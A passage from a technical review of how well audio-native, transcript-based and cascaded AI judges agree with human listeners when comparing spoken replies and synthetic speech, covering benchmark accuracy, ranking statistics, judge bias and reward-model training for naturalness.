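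SpeakBench's rule for combining the ratings also keeps the two judges' overall verdicts fairly similar. The judges had similar accuracy on content, and if a judge names a winner on content, that reply wins overall, whatever the judge thought of the voice.

The audio judge seems to use some information from the voice. On SpeakBench, its voice-quality ratings were 5.8 points more accurate than the transcript judge's guesses and well above the baseline of always giving the same answer. This advantage disappears on S2S-Arena. The rater called both voices good in 162 of the 314 pairs there, so always answering "both good" would score 51.6%. TRACE scored exactly that, the audio judge scored slightly higher, and the transcript judge scored highest despite having no information about the voices. The transcript judge probably gave the most common answer more often than the others did. Two people agreed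 on only 48.3% of these labels, so this part of the dataset can't separate good judges of voice quality from bad ones.

All three judges did badly on paralinguistics. On SpeakBench, a judge that always answered "both bad" would score about twice as high as TRACE and more than three times as high as the audio judge. The scores mainly reflect how readily each judge called both replies bad. A judge that never did so could score at most 22.9%, even if it got every other pair right, and the audio judge scored 21.4%. It clearly applied a much more generous standard than the rater, though it may still have been able to hear differences in delivery.

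Overall accuracy is more informative on SpeakBench than on S2S-Arena. On SpeakBench, always choosing the reply in the same position would score about 37%, and all three judges scored more than 60%. On S2S-Arena, always answering "both bad" would score slightly more than TRACE and at least 10 points more than the other two judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), which gives the same models whole conversations as either audio or transcripts, uses another simple baseline for pairwise judgements, always choosing the longer transcript.

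TRACE still did more than repeat one answer. Each judge's agreement rates on winners and bad pairs imply a kappa of roughly 0.4 for TRACE on S2S-Arena and 0.3 for the other two, compared with 0 for any constant answer. These values indicate some ability to tell the pairs apart, but not close agreement.

### What TRACE adds

TRACE takes its transcripts from Whisper-large-v3 and attaches a record of measured voice cues to each. For example, the record for one reply, a sentence read forwards and then in reverse order, lists its emotion as entirely "neutral", its quality as 4.31 out of 5, its average pitch as 139 hertz and its speed as 170 words a minute. The text model reads the transcripts and records for both replies, along with the text of the user's request, and gives ratings for content, voice quality and paralinguistics. A fixed "fusion rule" then turns the three ratings into an overall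 verdict. On SpeakBench, the reply with the better content wins. If content is tied, paralinguistics decides, and then voice quality. On S2S-Arena, a reply must pass on both content and paralinguistics to count as acceptable, and if neither reply does, the verdict is "both bad".

TRACE was significantly more accurate overall than either of the other judges on both datasets. Chandra and colleagues applied the same fusion rules to all three judges, but the rules helped TRACE much more on S2S-Arena, as a comparison with a simple majority vote over the three ratings shows. The figures are again accuracy in per cent.

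| Judge | SpeakBench, majority vote | SpeakBench, fusion rule | S2S-Arena, majority vote | S2S-Arena, fusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 58.0 | 61.1 | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Transcript | 61.2 | 62.7 | 34.4 | 45.9 |
| TRACE | 66.5 | 68.6 | 40.4 | 57.0 |

On SpeakBench, TRACE leads the audio judge by 8.5 points with majority voting and 7.5 with the fusion rule, so its advantage there comes from better ratings. On S2S-Arena, it leads by only 3.3 points with majority voting but by 9.5 with the fusion rule.

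The S2S-Arena rule readily produces "both bad" verdicts. If a judge prefers the first reply's content and the second reply's delivery, the rule counts each preference as a pass for the winner and a fail for the loser. Each reply then has one fail, so the verdict is "both bad", even though the judge may have found both acceptable. Because 58% of the dataset's overall labels are "both bad", these mistaken verdicts will often match the label.

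Chandra and colleagues justify the rule partly by the high share of "both bad" labels for paralinguistics on S2S-Arena, so they designed it with knowledge of the labels on which they then tested it. They would need to fix the rule first and then test it on pairs they had not used to design it to find out how much of the gain carries over to new data.

They also removed the measurements one group at a time, which shows where TRACE's better ratings come from. Without the sound-quality scores, its accuracy on voice quality in SpeakBench fell from 50.4% to 40.2%, almost exactly the transcript judge's level. Without the emotion scores, its overall accuracy on S2S-Arena fell from 57.0% to 42.4%, below both other judges. Pitch, loudness and speaking rate seem to have contributed little. Removing them raised overall accuracy on S2S-Arena to 59.9% and lowered it on SpeakBench by 1.5 points. Chandra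 and colleagues attribute variation of up to 3 points to randomness in Gemini's answers.

The emotion scores did not always help. When Chandra and colleagues removed them on SpeakBench, accuracy on paralinguistics rose from 39.6% to 46.2%. Many SpeakBench instructions ask for accents, changes of speed or sound effects, which emotion scores barely capture. The scores may even have caused the text model to wrongly approve some replies because they were rated happy or sad.

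### The same test with GPT-4o, and what it cost

Chandra and colleagues repeated the SpeakBench test with GPT-4o in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The audio judge scored 53.4% overall, the transcript judge 60.6% and TRACE 62.1%. TRACE still came first, but its 1.5-point lead over the transcript judge could easily be chance on 497 pairs. It was much better at rating voice quality (50.0% against 32.1%), but content decided most of the overall verdicts, so this made little difference to the total.

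The audio judge was also worse than the transcript judge on content, at 51.4% against 58.8%. Manakul and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-4o on spoken Chatbot Arena conversations, but their transcripts came from the much weaker Whisper-base. The datasets also differ, but the results are consistent with the idea that listening helps with content mainly when the transcripts are poor.

Running the audio judge on SpeakBench cost $12.53, of which $10.95 was for audio input. TRACE needed about an hour on a rented graphics processor, which cost 42 cents. TRACE's input text cost more than the transcript judge's, probably because each record lists pitch and loudness at many points in the reply.

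With GPT-4o, the audio judge cost the most and agreed least with the rater. TRACE cost about 50% more than the transcript judge for a small and uncertain gain in overall accuracy. The extra cost is easier to justify if a developer wants separate ratings of voice quality.

### Winners where listeners found none

Overall accuracy weights all errors equally, but naming a winner between two unacceptable replies can be particularly harmful. If a developer uses the verdicts as training data, the "winning" reply becomes an example for the model to follow. On S2S-Arena, Chandra and colleagues counted how often each judge made this error, and how often it chose the rater's winner when there was one.

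Among pairs that the rater had called "both bad" overall, the audio judge picked a winner in 70.7%, the transcript judge in 73.5% and TRACE in 48.6%. When the rater had picked a winner, the audio judge picked the same one 86.7% of the time, the transcript judge 84.1% and TRACE 73.5%. TRACE picked a winner in about 40 fewer "both bad" pairs than the audio judge, but missed about 15 more of the rater's winners.

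The audio and transcript judges are better than TRACE at picking the winner when both replies are usually acceptable, or when someone has already removed the pairs with two unacceptable replies. TRACE is safer when many replies fail, although it still picks a winner in nearly half of the bad pairs, where neither reply is acceptable. Its advantage on S2S-Arena depends heavily on how common bad pairs are. If only a tenth of the pairs had been bad, with a clear winner in nearly all the others, the audio judge would have been more accurate than TRACE.

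The wording of the judges' prompt may have led to some of the invented winners. The judges are told to answer "both bad" when the replies are "equally bad", but not to decide first whether each one is acceptable. A judge that follows this wording literally will name a winner when both replies are unacceptable but one is clearly worse. Chandra and colleagues say the annotators received the same written instructions, but under the relabelling rules such a pair is "both bad". Adding the acceptability check to the prompt would be an easy way to find out how many of the invented winners come from the wording.

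### How far the results carry over

The labels largely reflect the standards of two people, one for each dataset. Each rater's first impressions were compared with the later overall labels, and they matched in 74.9% of pairs on SpeakBench and 87.6% on S2S-Arena. Rating each dimension separately may have led the raters to reconsider. But people also change their answers when they repeat a task, and the two explanations can't be separated without a second set of immediate impressions.

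Chandra and colleagues also collected a second set of labels for a random subset of each dataset. On SpeakBench, the two sets agreed on 60.0% of overall labels, below TRACE's 68.6% accuracy. Chance is a likely explanation. The percentages in the table would fit a subset of about 50 pairs, and with so few, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 46 and 74%. Judges often exceed human–human agreement because researchers compare them with a majority vote, but here the reference labels came from one person. On S2S-Arena, human–human agreement was 75.0%, well above all three judges.

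Chandra and colleagues used both datasets in English, and they note that people in other cultures may expect different amounts of expression in a voice. Neither the transcript judge nor TRACE received the audio of the user's request. In the S2S-Arena task with the child, their input would have included the question but no indication that a child had asked it. TRACE could reject a reply for sounding flat, but it could not use the user's voice to determine what kind of reply was needed. The audio judge did receive the request as audio, but it still rated paralinguistics less accurately than TRACE.

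Newer judges working from text alone have agreed closely with humans about the outcome of a conversation. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 read conversations between two speech models and judged, for example, whether they had reached a decision and whether it was correct. Its ratings agreed with the majority of human experts in 89.3% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's did in 85.0%. The experts agreed with each other in 77 to 88% of cases. They listened to the recordings with subtitles, and almost everything they rated was in the words, so these results provide little evidence about whether a 2026 model could predict which of two voices people would prefer.

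*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's preferences between written replies with their preferences between the same replies in synthetic speech. Agreement was close to chance, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on transcripts. The preferences also shifted differently from one prompt to another, so no simple correction would turn readers' choices into listeners' choices. Careless listening is an unlikely cause, because ratings were as reliable after listening as after reading.

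The difference between this result and the transcript judge's 62.7% on SpeakBench probably comes from how much the replies differed in quality. SpeakBench compares systems of very unequal ability, and the rater found a clear content winner in 293 of the 497 pairs. A judge can identify many of those winners from the words alone. As voice assistants improve, more pairs will contain two good answers, and a transcript judge's agreement with listeners will probably fall.

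## Why can a judge rank systems well and still misjudge many single pairs?

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to be a close substitute for listeners when ranking systems on SpeakBench, but a rather poor one when judging single pairs. Manakul and colleagues used it to rank the benchmark's 13 systems, and its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.846 with the listeners' ranking. The correlation rose to 0.912 when they prompted the model separately about words, delivery and voice quality and took a majority vote. Months later, Chandra and colleagues used the same model as an audio-native judge, and it matched only 51.4% of the original SpeakBench labels.

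A judge can misjudge many single pairs and still rank systems well because a system's rank depends on its total over many comparisons. Errors that help a system on some pairs and hurt it on others largely cancel in that total.

### How errors cancel

Suppose listeners prefer system A to system B in 70% of pairs, with no ties. The judge agrees with them 60% of the time, whichever system they chose, and its errors are independent from pair to pair. It correctly picks A in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all pairs and wrongly picks A in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so it picks A in 54% overall.

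In general, if listeners prefer A in a share $p$ of pairs and the judge's accuracy is $a$, the judge favours A in a share

$$q = pa + (1-p)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The errors multiply A's margin over an even split by $2a-1$, here reducing it from 20 points to 4, but they can't reverse it as long as the judge is right more than half the time. With enough pairs, even a small margin becomes clear. A wins a majority of the judge's verdicts about 76% of the time with 100 pairs and 99% of the time with 1,000. Closely matched systems need far more pairs. If listeners prefer A in only 55% of pairs, the judge favours it in 51%, and 1,000 pairs give the right order only about 73% of the time.

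In the spoken Chatbot Arena results, rank correlation also rises with the number of comparisons. On a random sample of 1,000 comparisons, Manakul and colleagues measured rank correlations with the voters' ranking of 0.805 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.902 for GPT-4o-Audio, with no examples in the prompt. On all 7,800, both reached 0.973. Some of the gain occurs because more votes also make the voters' ranking more precise.

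Noise in the human labels also lowers accuracy on single pairs, whereas in a ranking, listeners' unusual choices cancel out too. In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for generated dialogue, the judge's half-credit agreement with individual annotators ranged from 65.2 to 73.1% across six dimensions. Agreement rose on every dimension, to between 65.9 and 81.6%, when the judge was compared with labels that at least two annotators shared.

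### Bias does not cancel

A systematic bias that moved 5 percentage points of the judge's verdicts from A to B would make it favour A in 49% of pairs instead of 54%. The table shows how often A wins a majority of the verdicts.

| Pairs judged | No bias | 5-point bias towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 25% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2% |

With the bias, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain. A 5-point bias is enough to reverse the ranking because the judge's random errors have already reduced A's margin to 4 points. If the judge had 80% accuracy, A's margin would have been 12 points, and A would still have ranked first despite the same bias.

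In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested text judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the voters on single comparisons (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30), but each judge's ranking of the systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.967 with the voters' ranking. For 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the voters' favourite at least 95% of the time.

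Claude Opus 5.5 failed to reach that standard on 8 of the 23 pairs, even with the largest samples available, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. Their rank correlations were 0.783 and 0.217, respectively. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor result.

Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems about 10 points higher than the voters did, and it ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports judges that overestimate the accuracy of models from their own provider. The Gemini ensemble shows no obvious sign of favoring its own provider on SpeakBench. It ranked the three Gemini-based systems second, fourth and seventh, and listeners ranked them second, fourth and sixth.

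A bias distorts a ranking only if it favours some systems over others. Manakul and colleagues explain that GPT-4o-Audio ranked the chatbots well despite preferring longer replies because this preference mainly affected close pairs and didn't favour any particular chatbot.

Combining several judges doesn't necessarily remove bias either. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges had a rank correlation of 0.900, below that of the two best judges alone. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* argues that treating judges as equally reliable when they aren't can make an evaluation "more confidently wrong" as data accumulates, and proposes estimating each judge's reliability together with the strength of the systems.

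### Three prompts and a vote

In the ensemble that reached 0.912, the lexical prompt instructs the model to pretend it is reading a transcript, even when the task is about an accent or Mandarin tones, and to judge whether the words are accurate, complete and well organised. The paralinguistic prompt covers tone, rhythm, expressiveness and any accent the user requested. The speech-quality prompt covers clarity, naturalness, fluency, pronunciation and background noise.

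Manakul and colleagues also tried adding four correctly labeled examples, joined into one recording. These are the Spearman correlations for the 13 SpeakBench systems.

| Prompting | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.731 | 0.846 |
| One prompt, four examples | 0.775 | 0.857 |
| Three prompts | 0.802 | 0.912 |
| Three prompts, four examples | 0.846 | 0.857 |

Voting changes how much each quality counts. A single prompt leaves the weighting of words and voice to the model, which may give the words most of the weight. With three votes, a reply that wins on delivery and voice quality beats one with better words. Without examples, voting raised the correlation by about 0.07 for both models.

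The gain may not hold for single pairs. Chandra and colleagues took a majority vote of three ratings from their audio judge, and it matched only 58.0% of the new SpeakBench labels. However, all three ratings came from one prompt, and the judge had four labels to choose from.

### What 13 systems can show

Manakul and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these correlations. An approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation $\rho$ over $n$ systems to

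$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converts the two results back. With 13 systems, a correlation of 0.91 has an interval of about 0.72 to 0.97, and 0.846 has one of about 0.55 to 0.95. The method was designed for Pearson correlations, and versions adapted to ranks give somewhat wider intervals.

The overlap alone doesn't rule out an improvement, because both set-ups ranked the same 13 systems and some of the uncertainty is shared. But the change in ranks is small. By the Spearman formula, the sum of squared rank differences fell by 24, from 56 to 32. Placing one system five ranks too high, and so moving the five systems it passed down by one each, would add 30. The 0.912 is also the best of eight results, so luck probably contributed to it. Luck probably also contributed to the apparent harm from adding examples to the Gemini ensemble.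 Manakul and colleagues suggest that the ensemble had already reached its limit, but a few chance swaps between similar systems could have the same effect.

The systems in SpeakBench are also easy to rank, since listeners' win rates run from 12% for Moshi to 80% for GPT-4o-Audio. By the published win rates, the Gemini ensemble placed all seven of the listeners' favourite systems above the other six. A judge that separated these two groups but ordered the systems within each at random would have an average correlation of 0.75 with listeners. Among the top seven, the ensemble's correlation with listeners was just 0.54.

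The judge's largest error was ranking a combination of speech recognition, Llama 3 and text-to-speech third, when listeners ranked it seventh. Four systems had win rates from the judge between 41.0% and 42.9%. With 82 instructions, the standard error of each rate is roughly 5 points, so the order of these four is mostly chance. The listeners' order is also uncertain. Each system appeared in about 78 of their comparisons on average, and the win rates of the systems they ranked fifth, sixth and seventh were within 1.4 points, so even a perfect judge would probably not have reproduced that order exactly.

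Text evaluation has the same problem. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more varied search systems to a test can raise the rank correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), a program that only checks whether an answer contains the reference text had an average rank correlation of 0.99, slightly above GPT-4's 0.98.

With fewer systems, a high correlation is even weaker evidence. In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained an audio-native judge to compare Chinese synthetic speech. On 207 pairs from four strong text-to-speech systems, it picked the listeners' choice only 65.4% of the time. Yet it ranked the four systems in the same order as the listeners, and its win rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with theirs. A random order would match the listeners' one time in 24. Fisher's method gives a confidence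 interval for the correlation from about zero to above 0.99, though the method is very rough with only four points.

The judge's win rates were less accurate than its ranking. It underestimated Qwen3-TTS's win rate by 14.6 points and overestimated OmniVoice's by 13.4, which moved both towards the middle. Many random errors would be expected to have this effect. But the judge's win rates for the other two systems were within a point of the human ones, so random errors that are equally common across systems can't be the whole explanation.

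### Two different win rates

In the SpeakBench ranking, Manakul and colleagues list an automatic and a human win rate for every system, but the two rates come from different comparisons. The automatic rate is how often the judge prefers a system to GPT-4o-Audio. The human rate is how often the system won in the 508 comparisons between randomly paired systems.

| System | Judge: wins against GPT-4o-Audio (%) | Listeners: wins against varied opponents (%) |
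|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.8 | 75.7 |
| DiVA with text-to-speech | 25.0 | 54.7 |
| Moshi | 0.3 | 11.9 |
| Average of all 13 systems | 29.7 | 50.6 |

GPT-4o-Audio's 50% is the value for a system compared with itself, so it doesn't mean that the judge rated it lower than listeners did. Every other system was compared only with GPT-4o-Audio, the listeners' favourite, so the automatic win rates average about 30%, and DiVA's 25% doesn't mean that the judge was harsher than listeners. In the human comparisons, each win for one system was a loss for another, so the average is close to 50%.

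The two rankings can still be compared if a system's results against GPT-4o-Audio are a good guide to its results against the other systems. They may not be, because a system that is strong where GPT-4o-Audio is weak could do unusually well against it. A cleaner test would have the judge compare the same 508 pairs as the listeners and would calculate both rankings the same way, as Han and Kim did with text. It would also give the judge's accuracy and rank correlation on the same data.

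### From leaderboards to training labels

A judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may be unfit to label single pairs for preference training. Training uses each verdict as a label instead of combining them into a ranking as a leaderboard does, so a judge with 60% accuracy mislabels 40% of the pairs.

Random errors also partly cancel in training, because the model learns from many pairs, but they make the labels much less informative. By the same formula as before, 60% accuracy reduces the average signal to a fifth of its size. Measuring that signal as precisely as with error-free labels would take roughly $1/(2a-1)^2 = 25$ times as many pairs, compared with about three times as many at 80% accuracy.

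Bias is a bigger danger in training than on a leaderboard. If a judge scores longer replies higher and every system gives replies of similar length on average, the bias does not change the ranking. But two replies sampled from the same model often differ in length, and the judge tends to label the longer one as better. The model can then learn to give longer replies whether or not listeners like them.

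Training pairs are also likely to be harder to judge than benchmark pairs. Lin and colleagues took their pairs from several continuations by a single model, which will usually be closer to each other in quality than Moshi's output is to GPT-4o-Audio's. Song and colleagues' judge was right on 84.4% of pairs with fairly obvious differences, but on only 65.4% of pairs from the four strong systems.

Manakul and colleagues recommend audio-native judges for comparing systems but consider them insufficient for assessing every aspect of the voice on single examples. A developer who wants training labels therefore needs to measure the judge's accuracy on pairs sampled from the model being trained and labelled by several listeners, rather than rely on a rank correlation. A few hundred such pairs would give the accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

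## How well do audio-native judges pick the more natural voice?

Developers of text-to-speech systems often compare two recordings of the same sentence to find out which sounds more like a person talking. A cascaded judge has little evidence for this comparison, because the two transcripts are identical unless a system drops or garbles a word or the recogniser transcribes one wrongly.

Song and colleagues tested how often listeners preferred the clip whose transcript had the lower character error rate, the Chinese counterpart of word error rate. This rule matched listeners on 18.8% of 400 pairs with fairly obvious differences, and on 6.8% of 207 pairs from four strong systems. A coin toss would score 50%. The rule probably scored so low because both transcripts often had the same error rate, and these ties counted as misses. In the clips from the strong systems, only 1.27% of characters were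 wrong.

### 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips

*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 99,000 pairs of clips for training and testing judges of naturalness. Both clips in a pair have the same text, which is in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. The clips come from six text-to-speech models that can imitate a voice from a short sample. Some samples were ordinary speech, and others were emotional, accented or whispered, or came from video-game characters.

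The 69 annotators came from a Chinese data-labelling firm and were trained for the task. They first marked whether each clip read its text correctly. Then they compared the two clips on a five-point scale from "A is significantly more natural" to "B is significantly more natural", with a tie in the middle. Two people labelled each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues estimate the market value of the annotation at about $70,000.

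Listeners often disagreed. When the scale was reduced to A, B or tie, two annotators gave the same label 50.7% of the time. Agreement was 69.0% after Zhang and colleagues removed the ties. For ordinary speech, it was 74.4% in Chinese but only 61.7% in English, the annotators' second language.

The test set is much cleaner than the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues first removed ties, which left 79,000 pairs. They then removed pairs in which the two clips' word error rates differed by 12 percentage points or more, which left 44,000, because they had noticed that when one clip was much harder to understand, listeners chose the other and paid less attention to naturalness. From these they drew 1,000 pairs on which all the annotators had picked the same clip.

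The word-error filter discarded 44% of the pairs with a clear preference, and these were the pairs on which a transcript would have been most useful. A cascaded judge could therefore still help to compare weak systems that garble their words, but it would be less reliable when the speech is expressive. Above a word error rate of about 12%, the recognisers' errors on expressive clips were only weakly related to whether annotators thought the text was read correctly.

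The test is easier than judging ordinary pairs because its labels had to be unanimous. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to reason before scoring, matched 70.5% of the test labels. With the same prompt, it matched about 60% of the training labels (25,000 of 42,000), which were decided by majority vote. A perfect test score may be out of reach because some unanimous labels will be due to chance. Two listeners guessing between A and B agree half the time.

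### Judges, predictors and detectors on the same test

Zhang and colleagues compared audio-native judges with word error rate, MOS predictors and deepfake detectors. A MOS predictor is a neural network that estimates the average score listeners would give a clip. A deepfake detector estimates how likely a clip is to be synthetic. For each measure, the clip with the better value (fewer errors, a higher predicted score or a lower probability of being fake) counted as more natural.

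| Method | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Audio-native judge | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o Audio (June 2025) | Audio-native judge | 67.4 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | Audio-native judge | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Audio-native judge | 66.5 |
| Content Enjoyment | MOS predictor | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Audio-native judge | 60.6 |
| Word error rate | Transcript measure | 57.9 |
| DNSMOS | MOS predictor | 57.9 |
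| UTMOS | MOS predictor | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | Audio-native judge | 50.5 |
| AASIST | Deepfake detector | 46.7 |
| ADV | Deepfake detector | 38.3 |

The best four judges are too close to rank with confidence, because with 1,000 pairs each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points. They clearly beat the other measures, but they still chose the wrong clip in almost a third of pairs on which the listeners were unanimous. The 69.1% comes from a prompt that asked only for scores. Asking for reasoning first raised it to 70.5%, but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 60.6% to 52.9%.

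ADV did worse than guessing. In about 62% of pairs, listeners preferred the clip it rated more likely to be fake, so its ratings, if reversed, would have agreed with listeners more often than any MOS predictor in the test. The detectors probably rely on traces of synthesis that have little to do with how natural a clip sounds.

A second test supports this explanation. Two voice actors recorded 500 English sentences, and a commercial system made a synthetic copy of each in the same voice. AASIST identified the human recording in 98.6% of pairs and ADV in 99.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 50.8%, about chance, and Kimi-Audio in 85.4%. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the human recording was always more natural and did not ask listeners which they preferred as more natural. If the copies were good enough, people might also have been close to chance, so Gemini's result doesn't show that it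 disagrees with human listeners.

Accuracy also depended heavily on language. On ordinary speech, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 81.6% of labels when both the voice sample and the text were Chinese, and 59.4% when both were English. The model may be worse at judging English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that English synthetic speech may instead be better, which would leave smaller differences to detect. The English labels are also less consistent, and native English speakers might have chosen differently.

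### Training on listeners' choices

Zhang and colleagues used the 42,000 training pairs to build a reward model, a judge whose verdicts can guide the training of other models. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in two stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash first wrote an assessment of every pair, covering intonation, pacing, clarity and overall naturalness, and scored both clips. Qwen learned to reproduce the assessments and scores for the 25,000 pairs where Gemini's choice matched the human label.

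Reinforcement learning used the other 17,000 pairs, on which Gemini's verdict had differed from the annotators'. Qwen generated several assessments of each pair. Each assessment received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the human label and −1 if it didn't, regardless of its explanation.

As a comparison, they trained the same model in a simpler way that produces no explanation. It gives each clip a single number $r$, and the probability that listeners prefer clip A to clip B is

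$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard choice for reward models.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores only | 69.1 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 72.7 |
| SpeechJudge, first stage | 75.3 |
| SpeechJudge, both stages | 77.2 |
| SpeechJudge, both stages, majority of 10 verdicts | 79.4 |

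Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from the human labels, since even the Bradley–Terry model gained 12 points from them. Writing an assessment before choosing added a few more points. However, the training and test clips came from the same six text-to-speech models. SpeechJudge chose the human voice in 62.4% of pairs when a human recording was paired with its commercial copy, and the Bradley–Terry model did so in 50.4%.

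The SpeechJudge reward model is modestly useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues had a speech model produce 100 versions of each sentence and used SpeechJudge to choose the best. Listeners preferred the chosen version to a random one in 43.0% of comparisons and preferred the random one in 30.2%.

Training a new text-to-speech model with SpeechJudge raised its naturalness by 0.25 ± 0.09 points in direct comparisons with the untrained version. Training on an older set of intelligibility labels raised naturalness by 0.18 ± 0.07 points. The difference between these gains could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that a judge of naturalness produces better training labels than a measure of intelligibility.

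Some developers already report an audio-native judge's verdicts instead of listening-test results. *M5-TTS* (2026) uses an in-house judge trained on about 100,000 human preferences to compare naturalness, and reports that the judge agreed well with people in internal evaluations.

### Specialised predictors and unfamiliar speech

UTMOS was barely better than chance on SpeechJudge's test, but it did well when Manakul and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o-Audio on older data. They drew 200 pairs from each of three datasets. Listeners had rated naturalness in the English set, quality under added noise in the Mandarin set, and pronunciation in the Thai set. Two new annotators judged the same pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the clip with the higher MOS.

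| Judge | English | Mandarin | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio (December 2024) | 70.5 | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio with four examples | 71.0 | 74.5 | 64.0 |
| UTMOS | 77.5 | 71.5 | 53.5 |
| MOSANET+ | 85.0 | 77.5 | 62.5 |
| SALMONN, fine-tuned to predict MOS | 82.0 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Human annotators | 71.0 | 78.0 | 77.5 |

All three specialised predictors beat GPT-4o-Audio on English. They had learned from large numbers of listener ratings. Manakul and colleagues estimate that these ratings took between 25 and 650 hours to collect, compared with less than 0.2 hours for the four examples given to GPT-4o-Audio. SALMONN had also trained on other clips from the English dataset, and MOSANET+ on Mandarin data of the same kind as the test data.

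No predictor did better than GPT-4o-Audio on Thai, and UTMOS was close to chance. Manakul and colleagues conclude that audio-native judges handle unfamiliar data better. That may be true, but the Thai test changed both the language and the quality being rated, and a model trained to predict naturalness would not necessarily detect mispronounced words. The 3-point gap between GPT-4o-Audio and MOSANET+ is also too small to mean much with 200 pairs.

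GPT-4o-Audio did about as well as the human annotators on English, but the pairs were unusually easy because Manakul and colleagues kept only those whose scores differed by more than one MOS point, a large gap on a five-point scale. Averaged ratings contain less individual error than one annotator's choices, so the predictors' higher scores don't mean that they detect more than people do.

UTMOS seems to lose more accuracy on newer voices than GPT-4o-Audio does. Its agreement with listeners fell from 77.5% on the older English clips to 53.7% on SpeechJudge's test. GPT-4o-Audio's fell only from 70.5% to 67.4%, although the later test used a newer version of the model. The tests also differ in language and in how far apart the clips are, but UTMOS seems to have learned to detect faults that modern systems rarely make.

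When GPT-4o-Audio's prompt included the correct text, its accuracy on these datasets fell by 0.5 points for English, 4.5 for Mandarin and 1.0 for Thai. The text did help in a separate test of whether two recordings of a word had the same pronunciation, raising accuracy from 46.0% to 63.0%.

### Why a comparison works better than a score

The figures above come from judges that heard both clips together. When Manakul and colleagues had GPT-4o-Audio score each clip separately from 1 to 5, its accuracy on the English pairs fell from 70.5% to 52.8%. Giving it four examples joined into one recording raised this only to 55.3%. The best result with separate scoring on any of the three datasets was 59.3%, on Mandarin.

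Part of the drop may come from tied scores. Manakul and colleagues gave half credit when both clips received the same score, and a judge that uses only a few values will often produce ties. Suppose it gives equal scores in 80% of pairs and picks the better clip in 70% of the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 54%. A finer scale might reduce ties and recover some of the lost accuracy.

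The scores were also far from the listeners' averages. The mean squared error was 3.31 on English, 3.40 on Mandarin and 3.19 on Thai, or a typical error of about 1.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. A judge that gave every clip a 3 would probably have a typical error well below 1.8, because averages over many listeners rarely come close to 1 or 5. With the joined examples, GPT-4o-Audio's typical error fell to between 1.3 and 1.7 points.

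Judges probably do better when they can compare the two clips directly, whether they pick one or score each. Zhang and colleagues also asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each clip, but they gave the judge both clips in the same prompt. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy with this method was close to its pairwise result on the older English clips.

### Learning from 300 human comparisons

*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used only about 300 human labels to train a judge for a task that resembles dubbing, whereas SpeechJudge needed tens of thousands. The judge is given an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, and picks the better version overall. It also compares the versions on five qualities: how well they match the original's speaker, emotion and timing, how authentic the pronunciation is, and whether there are audible faults. A natural voice can therefore lose if it doesn't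 suit the original.

Native Japanese listeners, usually three per comparison, labelled 315 comparisons for development and 290 for testing. Huo and colleagues first tried Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge without training it. When judging separate qualities, it picked a winner too often, calling a tie in 19.8% of cases compared with 55.1% for listeners.

Huo and colleagues used the development labels to correct this. They tried 14 acoustic measurements, such as the similarity between two speakers' voices and the difference in duration, and kept those that helped predict listeners' verdicts on held-out comparisons. A logistic regression turned each measured difference into probabilities for A, tie and B. Gemini received these probabilities as hints alongside the audio and could overrule them. It then labelled almost 12,000 new comparisons, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 7,840 of them.

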